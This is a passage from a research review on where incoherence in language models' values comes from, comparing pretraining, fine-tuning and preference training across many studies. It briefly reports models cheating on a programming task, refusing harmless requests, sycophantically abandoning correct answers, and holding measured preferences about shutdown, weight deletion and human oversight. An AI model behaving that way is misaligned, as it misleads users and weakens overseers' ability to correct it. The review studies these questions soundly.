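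Ajayi and colleagues also lacked the hardware to have the base model compare the steps of a ladder with each other, which every other model did. So we don't know how many of the base model's dips contradict its own preferences.

The base model therefore has a recognizable ordering before any post-training, along with many reversals of unknown size. This shows that a model can fail this test without raters, but the drop in failures from 90% to 20% isn't a fair measure of what post-training did. Raters may also have influenced a recent base model indirectly, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text from which a model can learn some of their preferences.

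### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing one base model with its finished version can show that post-training changed something, but not how much the result depends on the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both the base model and the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, which developers had already used to fine-tune these models. They call this design *cross-tuning*. If fine-tuning determines a model's biases, models trained on the same collection should resemble each other, whereas if pretraining does, models with the same base should.

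They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases. Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains something meant to sway the answer. In one anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from -1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction the bias predicts.

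Each model therefore has a list of scores, and Itzhak and colleagues measured how far apart the lists were. They summarized the grouping with a *silhouette score*, which for each model is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups hardly differ.

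| | Grouped by base model | Grouped by fine-tuning data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, one figure per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Silhouette score, separate figures for each scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Average distance within groups, one figure per bias | 1.183 | 1.235 | 1.253 |
| Average distance between groups, one figure per bias | 1.327 | 1.282 | 1.267 |

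Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues also found that the base model mattered more in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But all the silhouette scores are low, so neither factor separates the models into distinct groups.

Chance had a large effect on some biases. The three versions of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 differed only in their random seeds, yet they scored -0.53, -0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The first two strongly favored change and the third favored the status quo. A researcher who trained only one model on each group's ratings could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the raters.

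The base models showed little of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues trace to pretraining. On a test of whether a model judges valid arguments by how believable their conclusions are, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning, and its developers' fine-tuned version scored -0.32. T5 went from -0.03 to 0.50. In the cross-tuning experiment, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever examples they learned from. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, and the base model determined its direction. The researchers call the base model's contribution a *latent bias*, which they infer from this pattern rather than observe directly.

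The base model's influence also comes from more than its training text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the opinions of the millions of people who wrote that text affected the result.

The main limitation of this study as a test of the rater explanation is that Itzhak and colleagues swapped the examples models were trained to imitate but did not vary any preference judgments. A base model that keeps its biases through supervised fine-tuning might still lose them in preference training. Most of the 32 biases also have little to do with whether a model's values contradict each other.

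The bias closest to prompt dependence is the framing effect, where the same information leads to different conclusions depending on how it is presented. OLMo's average scores were 0.52 when fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and 0.47 on Flan, while T5's were 0.13 and 0.11. The base model made much more difference than the fine-tuning data in these runs, but the order of the two models reversed in the versions that the original developers had fine-tuned, where OLMo scored 0.35 and T5 scored 0.44. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues had adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used a fraction of the Flan examples, so the contrast between the two base models may come from their method or from chance.

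### Reward models inherit values too

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model to give scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the reward model keeps some of the original language model's values.

Researchers had ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that one Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variations of "Freedom".

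The new study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as they should if the models really differ in what they favor. The differences were of medium size, and they are relative. The ten words that Llama-based models scored highest still included more about communion (3.7 on average) than about agency (2.3).

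Christian and colleagues then calculated how likely the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to answer with each word. They found the same split in the versions that had only been pretrained, so this part of the difference existed before any human feedback.

To see whether preference data would remove the difference between Gemma and Llama, the researchers trained their own reward models from both, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped changing about a third of the way through training. They repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. Roughly 100,000 were needed to reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama. The gap between Llama and a third model, Qwen, remained even at 106,000.

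Other developers had trained a pair of reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed strikingly. But their training method deliberately preserved some of the language model's original abilities, and it may have preserved its values too. Christian and colleagues also started their own experiments from versions of Gemma and Llama that had already been through post-training, so the gap at the start of those runs didn't come purely from pretraining.

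The raters and their verdicts were the same for both models, so they can't explain why one came to favor freedom and the other love. But a model that always ranks love above freedom is coherent, so this difference bears only indirectly on incoherent values, and it concerns questions that the preference data hardly cover.

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, preference training doesn't change the starting model's tendencies. But Christian and colleagues' results suggest that where raters have provided little guidance, a reward model may favor whatever its own base model favored instead of scoring the answers equally. If the base model's preference reversed when the question was reworded, the reward model's could too, and preference training would then strengthen the contradiction. This is speculative. The preferences for agency and communion aren't an example, because they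 held up across many phrasings of the question.

### Moral concepts in base models

Base models also seem to learn several distinct moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models and the post-trained version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

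For each moral concern, such as loyalty, they recorded a model's activity on short scenarios about that concern, then subtracted its average activity on other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that should represent the concern. To check this, they ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern and measured how strongly the activity for each post pointed in each direction.

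The directions distinguished the concerns in ways that matched people's judgments. Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training changes it selectively. When they added one of the directions to a model's activity as it answered, its moral judgments shifted predictably, so the directions influence those judgments and don't only reflect the topic of the text.

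The separate directions make it more plausible that a base model could give conflicting moral answers, because different concerns can push its judgment toward different answers. But someone can understand both loyalty and fairness and still weigh them consistently. A contradiction arises only if something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question, determines which concern takes priority. The separate directions don't show how often that happens.

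### A bias that appears after chatbot training

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against pretraining as the main source of the incoherence. In this study, four chat models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media reports the size of the effect for questions about whether someone was wrong to do something or would be wrong not to do it. People's answers to the two forms differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

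The models also had a strong *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing. On questions that set a person's own interests against other people's, human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required no action.

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In the abstract of a 2024 version of their paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

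The three versions share their pretraining, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of post-training than comparing unrelated models would. But the experiment covers only one family of models. Chatbot training includes both imitation of example answers and preference training, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects or isolate the effect of having many raters.

Disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain these biases. All four chat models leaned towards "no" and towards inaction, and disagreement alone gives no reason to expect that direction over the opposite one. Evenly split raters would mostly preserve a model's existing tendencies, and the pretrained Llama did not lean towards "no", although supervised fine-tuning could have added that lean before any rater compared its answers. A preference for cautious answers, whether shared by most raters or requested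 by the developer, would better explain the direction.

Centaur is also a problem for the idea that learning from many inconsistent people is enough to cause such biases, because it learned from the choices of participants in psychology experiments, who disagree with each other. However, Centaur learned to predict what people choose, whereas preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of. People show little yes–no bias, so we wouldn't expect a model to acquire much of it by imitating their choices.

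The study is weaker evidence that base models have coherent values. A yes–no bias is an average, so a model can have none and still contradict itself often. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would say "yes" half the time under either wording, so its bias would be zero, but it would give the same answer to two opposite questions half the time. A model that always says "no" contradicts itself on every such pair. The chatbot version of Llama could therefore contradict itself more than the pretrained version even if the pretrained version isn't consistent either.

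That might also explain why GLM-4.5 seemed to improve with post-training while Llama 3.1 seemed to get worse. Post-training may make a model's preferences firmer, which removes small reversals, but also give it a general tendency to say "no". The first change would improve scores on the ladder test, but the second would barely affect them because the test contains no yes/no questions. Itzhak and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since fine-tuning brought out biases that the base models hardly showed, and the effect of the same examples varied between base models.

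### Are contested topics the least coherent?

Ajayi and colleagues offer another argument that the incoherence comes from pretraining. They found that models did worst on ladders about religion and personal freedom, and best on ladders about life and species. They argue that the training text contains real moral disagreement about the first two topics and much less about life and species, and that ordinary imprecision would have affected every topic equally. On this view, a model that contradicts itself about religion is reproducing contradictions in its training text.

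| Topic | Ladders | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal freedom | 3 | 38% | 39% |
| Religion | 1 | 40% | 43% |
| Life and species | 4 | 68% | 89% |

The differences are large, but they are based on only eight ladders. The result for religion comes from one set of seven statements, so one badly worded statement could lower every model's score. Ajayi and colleagues excluded several other religious outcomes, such as a 20% increase in the number of Hindus or atheists, mostly because these had no obvious better or worse version.

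They also point out that reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least coherent. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Each model has only 30 curves about religion, from one ladder and 30 fixed statements, so the rise on that topic is a difference of one curve.

American politics would be a better test of the idea, because it has 29 ladders and writers disagree about it. Personal freedom and religion had the two lowest averages, so politics must have averaged higher than both. Ajayi and colleagues did not measure how much writers disagreed about each topic in the training text, and without that measure it is too easy to decide which topics are contested after seeing the results.

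The models' weakest topics also differed. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on religion and on romantic relationships between people and AI, while Mistral Small's weakest topic was personal freedom, at 26%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this reflects differences in the models' training data. That is possible, but it weakens the argument that the incoherence comes from disagreement in the text that all these models presumably share.

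Ordinary imprecision also wouldn't affect every topic equally, because random errors matter most where options are close in value. Outcomes about saving species may nearly always beat the fixed statements, or nearly always lose to them, while outcomes about religion may be more evenly matched with them. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed on 100% of its life and species curves, but some of those curves may have passed because they were flat.

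Even if incoherence is concentrated in contested topics, that wouldn't show whether it comes from pretraining text or from raters, because people who disagree about religion when they write also disagree about it when they rate answers. The two explanations make different predictions about a base model, which should already be least coherent on the same topics if the text is responsible. Ajayi and colleagues do not discuss whether GLM-4.5's least coherent topics were the same before and after post-training, and a single ladder about religion would be too little evidence to settle the question.

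## What does preference training change, with and without human raters?

Raters' judgments enter a model through preference training, so if raters make a model's values incoherent, the contradictions should appear or grow at that stage. Several research teams have tracked a model's values through post-training, but most measured which values the model expresses, not whether those values are coherent. A model that switches from supporting immigration to opposing it may be just as consistent as before. A model's average answer can also stay the same while its individual answers start to contradict each other.

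### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic, so a rise of 0.10 in support means that the average probability of support rose by 10 percentage points.

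Supervised fine-tuning changed the averages quickly. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model. WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38 in Llama 3 3B, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged but raised support by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. The people who built these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

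For preference training, Bhatia and colleagues used DPO, its relative SimPO, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs a separate reward model. They trained on two datasets, HH-RLHF, which contains judgments by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and UltraFeedback, which contains AI feedback. The model's opinions on abortion stayed fairly stable with both. This is the closest any study in this section comes to comparing preference training with and without human raters, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

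Bhatia and colleagues think that opinions changed so little because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets express nearly the same opinions and differ mainly in length, tone and style. If supportive answers are as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, training doesn't reward one opinion over another. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that raters disagree mostly about length and format. When ratings contain little information about values, they can't pass on much of the raters' disagreement about values.

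However, their conclusion that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift" is too strong. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. Neutral answers became less common with all three methods on all three topics for which they list figures.

They also tested their explanation by having a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of this dataset, the supportive answer was always the preferred one. The table shows how much each kind of training changed support for immigration in Llama 3 3B.

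| Training | Data | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Alpaca | +0.15 |
| PPO | UltraFeedback | +0.11 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | +0.02 |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | +0.18 |
| PPO | Supportive answer always wins | 0.00 |
| DPO | Supportive answer always wins | +0.53 |
| SimPO | Supportive answer always wins | +0.15 |

Only the DPO results clearly fit the explanation. PPO and SimPO changed support slightly less with the contrasting answers than with UltraFeedback, from which the model supposedly had little to learn about immigration. The runs may have started from different fine-tuned versions of the model, so the comparison is rough. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes.

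In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that contrasting answers matter. They searched existing preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a particular value, and found 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values. After some neutral fine-tuning, they trained four base models on each value separately. DPO consistently moved the models toward the intended value. Ordinary preference data therefore contains information about values, but a developer who trains on all of it mixes these pairs with many others that favor different values or none.

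Training on one value also changed how strongly the models favored others. The written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether they would change together (a rank correlation of 0.05), while the models' internal activity predicted it moderately well (0.45). So even when raters agree about one value, training on their judgments could change other values in the model that they never considered.

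### Other evidence about the stages

Google's Gemini models seem to fit Bhatia and colleagues' account. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished models. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on safety tests, including how often they cheated on a programming task and refused harmless requests. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. The result also doesn't rule out that raters had an influence, because developers can use human judgments to choose fine-tuning examples.

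*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) shows how much fine-tuning can change a value without any preference judgments. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on texts about compassion for animals scored 60.2% on 30 English questions that test moral consideration of animals. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. When it was fine-tuned on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the starting score.

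They also tried reinforcement learning with reward models, testing it on a larger set of questions in several languages. The starting model's results work out to about 44% on that set. The score fell to 15.4% after training for helpfulness and 30.3% after training for coding, so in this case coding did not preserve the value either. The two runs used different reward models and different prompts, so it is hard to say why the score fell further after training for helpfulness.

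The clearest evidence that a model's values can still change after supervised fine-tuning comes from OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model whose developers released copies from every stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) tested the model on 43,960 requests, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the values at each stage. The ranking changed substantially in supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and again in direct preference optimization (DPO), but very little in the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

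Values related to safety rose in the ranking during fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Many of these changes reflect how willing the model is to comply with requests. On the original test, the answers that best express values like respect for intellectual property are often refusals, so many such values fall together when a model becomes more willing to comply. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the changes still followed this pattern, though less closely. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the preference data alone predicted the changes during DPO with a rank correlation of 0.74.

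The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions on public issues, and the winning and losing answers in their data were similar on those issues. The answers in OLMo's preference data could easily differ more in willingness to comply. OLMo's data also contained no human judgments, so preference training can change a model's values considerably without any human raters. Because the method summarizes the model with one ranking at each stage, it doesn't show whether the model's choices became more or less coherent.

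Models with the same base model can have very different preferences, judging by two that Hung (2026) compared in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Hermes 3 share a base model but had different post-training. Hung used several kinds of question to measure their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work. The two models' preferences had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama's preferences were much closer to those of GPT-5.6 Sol (0.57) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.60), which have different base models.

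However, Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the prompts. More than half its replies were malformed, and its preferences correlated weakly with those of every other model, never above 0.26. Hung acknowledges that random noise would produce the same pattern. With only 15 outcomes, a measured correlation of 0.05 is also compatible with a true value from about -0.5 to 0.5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that post-training replaced the base model's preferences. It can't show the effect of raters, because Hung doesn't describe how the two models' post-training differed.

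### Training on two groups' opinions

If disagreement in the training data is the problem, a model trained on an even mixture of opposing opinions should be less stable than one trained on a single side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built 11 training sets, varying one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models on these sets using supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both.

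They measured each model's leaning with an agreement score,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 120 questions and the Republican answer to 60, its agreement with Democrats is 0.67.

On questions that the training data covered in different words, the models' agreement with the larger group was typically higher than that group's share of the data. Always choosing the most likely answer could explain part of this, since it turns a 70% majority into a unanimous one, but the effect remained when Liu, Xu and colleagues used the full probabilities of the answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with the larger group roughly matched its share of the data.

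Training on a divided population therefore tended to produce a one-sided model rather than an evenly divided one. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, similarly reports that alignment training narrows the range of values that models express. Narrower values may be more coherent, but not necessarily. For example, a model that always answers "no" gives a narrow range of answers but rejects both a statement and its negation.

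The experiment also supports the earlier prediction that evenly split verdicts leave a model's tendencies in place. Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different political mixtures, and the copies' agreement scores with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought the copies close to neutral, while DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and correcting an extreme copy required a clear majority of opinions from the other party.

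The best evidence for the rater explanation comes from attempts to make the trained models change their answers. The table gives the share of answers that flipped under two interventions, called endorsement and override, that leave the model's parameters unchanged. It covers copies of Llama 3.1 8B that went through two stages of training.

| Leaning after first stage | Leaning after second stage | Flipped by endorsement | Flipped by override |
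|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 21% | 58% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 9% | 39% |
| Neutral | Republican | 2% | 10% |
| Republican | Republican | 0% | 2% |

Models that stayed neutral were far easier to flip than models that were Republican throughout. This fits the earlier conjecture that evenly split raters leave a model without a clear leaning, so the prompt determines its answer.

This shows an effect of mixed training data rather than of having many raters, since one person who answered each way half the time could have produced the same mixture. The conflict also began in the supervised fine-tuning examples, before any preference training. Pressing a model to change its answer is a harsher test than rewording a question, so the flip rates don't directly measure prompt dependence. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not report preference cycles or compare answers to opposite versions of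 a question.

### Are models more coherent without human raters?

Two of the models in which Chawla and colleagues found several rankings appear to have had little or no direct training on human verdicts. One is OLMo 3 7B Think, which is related to the Instruct model but reasons before it answers. According to its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples, whose reasoning and answers came largely from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

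The developers call this use of DPO *delta learning*, because the model learns from the difference in quality between two answers. Training OLMo to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers had made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to worse ones improved it. Nobody has to compare the answers in each pair, so this stage involved no disagreement between raters and no changes of mind by a single rater.

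Of the seven models, OLMo still fell furthest below the consistency that a single noisy ranking would produce on the moral dilemmas, the jokes and the city populations. Leaving human raters out of these stages did not make OLMo coherent. It may not have made OLMo less coherent either, since OLMo was also the smallest of the seven and smaller models are often less coherent anyway.

The other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a Qwen model trained by distillation from DeepSeek R1. Chawla and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, which is the same size. The distilled model's excess shortfall was about twice as large on the moral dilemmas (0.078 compared with 0.039) but smaller on the other three tasks. The two models differ in ways besides their exposure to human raters, such as whether they reason before answering, so this comparison doesn't favor either kind of training.

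Preference training without human raters can make a model less steady. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B Instruct 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The final reinforcement learning made little difference. The questions tested facts rather than values, but giving in to an objection that contains no argument is much like the persona drift in which Qwen 3 32B came to flatter a user.

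About half of OLMo's preference pairs came from delta learning, with Qwen3 32B writing the winning answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writing the losing one. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B did. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on the delta learning pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the pairs so that the smaller model's answers won, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time.

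Almost none of the training examples showed a user objecting to a fact, and Blank and colleagues found none in which the model wrongly gave in. To see how the habit could spread anyway, suppose that someone shows you two answers and asks which came from the larger model. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the model behind the chosen answers would write answer y, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the model behind the rejected ones. The probability that answer 1 is the chosen one is

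$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}=\sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad r_i=\ln\frac{p_C(y_i)}{p_R(y_i)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The scores that best fit the pairs therefore measure how much more typical an answer is of one model than of the other. They reward everything that distinguishes the two models, including habits the developer never meant to teach.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two answering models' rates of giving in correlated at 0.83 with the trained model's rate. The effect depended on which models wrote the answers as well as on the training method. Tülu 3 8B, whose developers used a GPT judge to choose among answers from a pool of models, gave in slightly less often after DPO. Its rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced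 those answers with new ones from the two Qwen models.

These models may still have inherited human judgments indirectly. Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1 had their own post-training, and any human ratings used there could have influenced the answers they wrote or preferred. Liu, Xu and colleagues showed that such inheritance can be hard to notice. When they used versions of Llama 3.1 8B with known political leanings to teach smaller models, the smaller models acquired those leanings even though the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions.

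Contradictions could in principle be passed on in the same way. Majorities of the 100 raters described earlier preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If a judge learned those three preferences from separate questions and then labeled the data for a new model, the new model could learn the cycle without training on the raters' own labels. The labels it did train on would appear to come from a single judge, with no sign of the raters' disagreement.

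AI judges have preference cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied them and found, according to Chawla and colleagues' summary, that a judge's ranking of models depends on which model it compares them with. Suppose a judge prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. If it compares every model with B, A ranks above C, even though the judge prefers C's answers to A's when it compares them directly. Replacing a crowd with such a judge removes the disagreement between raters, but the judge's verdicts can still contradict each other.

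The judge's cycles could come from human ratings, from pretraining or from the way the researchers asked for a verdict. Models like OLMo 3 7B Think therefore show that incoherence can occur without direct training on human comparisons, but they don't rule out the influence of human raters unless the models used to train them were also free of human ratings.

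## How much depends on the prompt and the test?

Some contradictions may arise only when researchers ask a model for its preferences. Two ways of testing can give very different impressions of similar models. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of sets of three options formed a preference cycle in the largest models they tested. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of their tests.

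The researchers had eight models play a game in which a model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five of the six versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or closer human oversight, graded from 0 to 10. In the other version there was no penalty, but choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each level. A model with a preference against deletion should choose 3 when the penalty is low and stop choosing it when the penalty is high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and the change came between levels 4 and 5.

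Only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome met the criteria for coherence, and 26 showed no trade-off. But a model can ignore the outcome without contradicting itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same answers about shutdown at every level. The prompt sets the goal of maximizing points, so a model that always takes three points is following instructions. Such a model would pass Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test, which counts a flat curve as coherent, but in this game flat answers count as evidence that the model has no preferences.

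The criteria also leave little room for chance. A model's choices could stay the same from one level to the next, but they did not count as coherent if they ever reversed direction. If a model takes the three points half the time, its rate in 50 runs will typically be off by about seven percentage points, which can easily produce a small reversal. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, but Mikaelson and colleagues still classified this as a weak trade-off because the pattern was unstable. The 10.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models contradict themselves.

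### The same outcomes through five instruments

Studies like these are hard to compare because they use different outcomes, models and instruments. Hung put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models through five instruments, and measured everything five times. One instrument was a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues. In another, Hung asked the model to predict its own choice. Two were points games like the one above, one with the outcome graded in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth, Hung asked the model directly for the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

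Hung's calculation needs a score for every combination, and three models were missing some. Hermes 3 hit the length limit on about a third of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, so those answers gave no ranking of outcomes. Llama 3.1 70B seems to have lacked only about five of its 375 scores, but that was enough to exclude it. The results therefore cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

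Hung put the scores on a common scale and divided their variation among the possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Different results when the same measurement is repeated | 31.1% |
| Effects of the instrument on how all the models rank the outcomes | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the instrument | 18.6% |
| A ranking of the outcomes that all models and instruments share | 17.9% |
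| Differences between models that survive a change of instrument | 2.7% |

Differences between models' rankings account for 21.3% of the variation. Of that 21.3%, 87.6% depends on the instrument and the other 12.4% is consistent across instruments. For example, one model might rank free time higher than another model does in forced choices but lower in the points game, so you could not say which of them values free time more without naming the instrument.

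Noise alone can make the instrument seem to matter. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model's preferences were the same on every instrument. The calculation still attributed 27.8% of the differences to the instrument on average, and less than 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. The share in the real study is far above that benchmark.

The result is also fairly robust. The estimate stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes that fitted the verbal scale poorly. Leaving out one model at a time matters because the main analysis included Gemini, which gave zero as its answer to 96% of the exchange-rate questions. Putting scores that vary so little on a common scale can magnify trivial differences.

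The 87.6% figure covers only the differences between models, so it does not mean that the prompt determines 87.6% of a model's preferences. These differences were small, since the average rankings of the five models correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95. When models largely agree, any test will find little to distinguish them. Some differences were consistent, especially those about human oversight, for which Hung estimated a reliability of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, the estimated reliability was zero.

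A model can also respond differently to two instruments without contradicting itself. Someone may prefer a quiet office to a noisy one and still refuse to give up any pay for it. Averaged over all eight models, rankings from forced choices and from predictions of those choices correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal points games correlated at 0.86. But forced choices had almost no correlation with the numerical game (0.01) and a negative one with the verbal game (-0.29), although Hung can't rule out a scoring error in the verbal game. Replacing numbers with words mattered much less than replacing a choice between outcomes with an offer of points. Much of the instrument effect probably comes from asking a different question, which isn't strictly prompt dependence.

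### Retelling a moral dilemma

Rewording one question is a more direct test. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The researchers then changed the story or the way they asked for a verdict.

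| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A hint about who is to blame | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |

The system prompt is a separate message in which developers usually put standing instructions.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than asking again, because when they ran the original prompt three times, the verdicts were not all the same in 8.3% of cases. That comparison is too generous to the models. When three runs split two to one, only one of them departs from the majority, so a single new run would probably differ from the majority verdict in only 3% to 6% of cases. Trivial edits may therefore have a small effect of their own.

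Changing the point of view clearly flips more answers than repeating the same prompt, but it changes more than the wording. The researchers retold each story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, and adapted their instructions to match, so some flips may come from the new instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can also subtly change how much agency or intent it implies.

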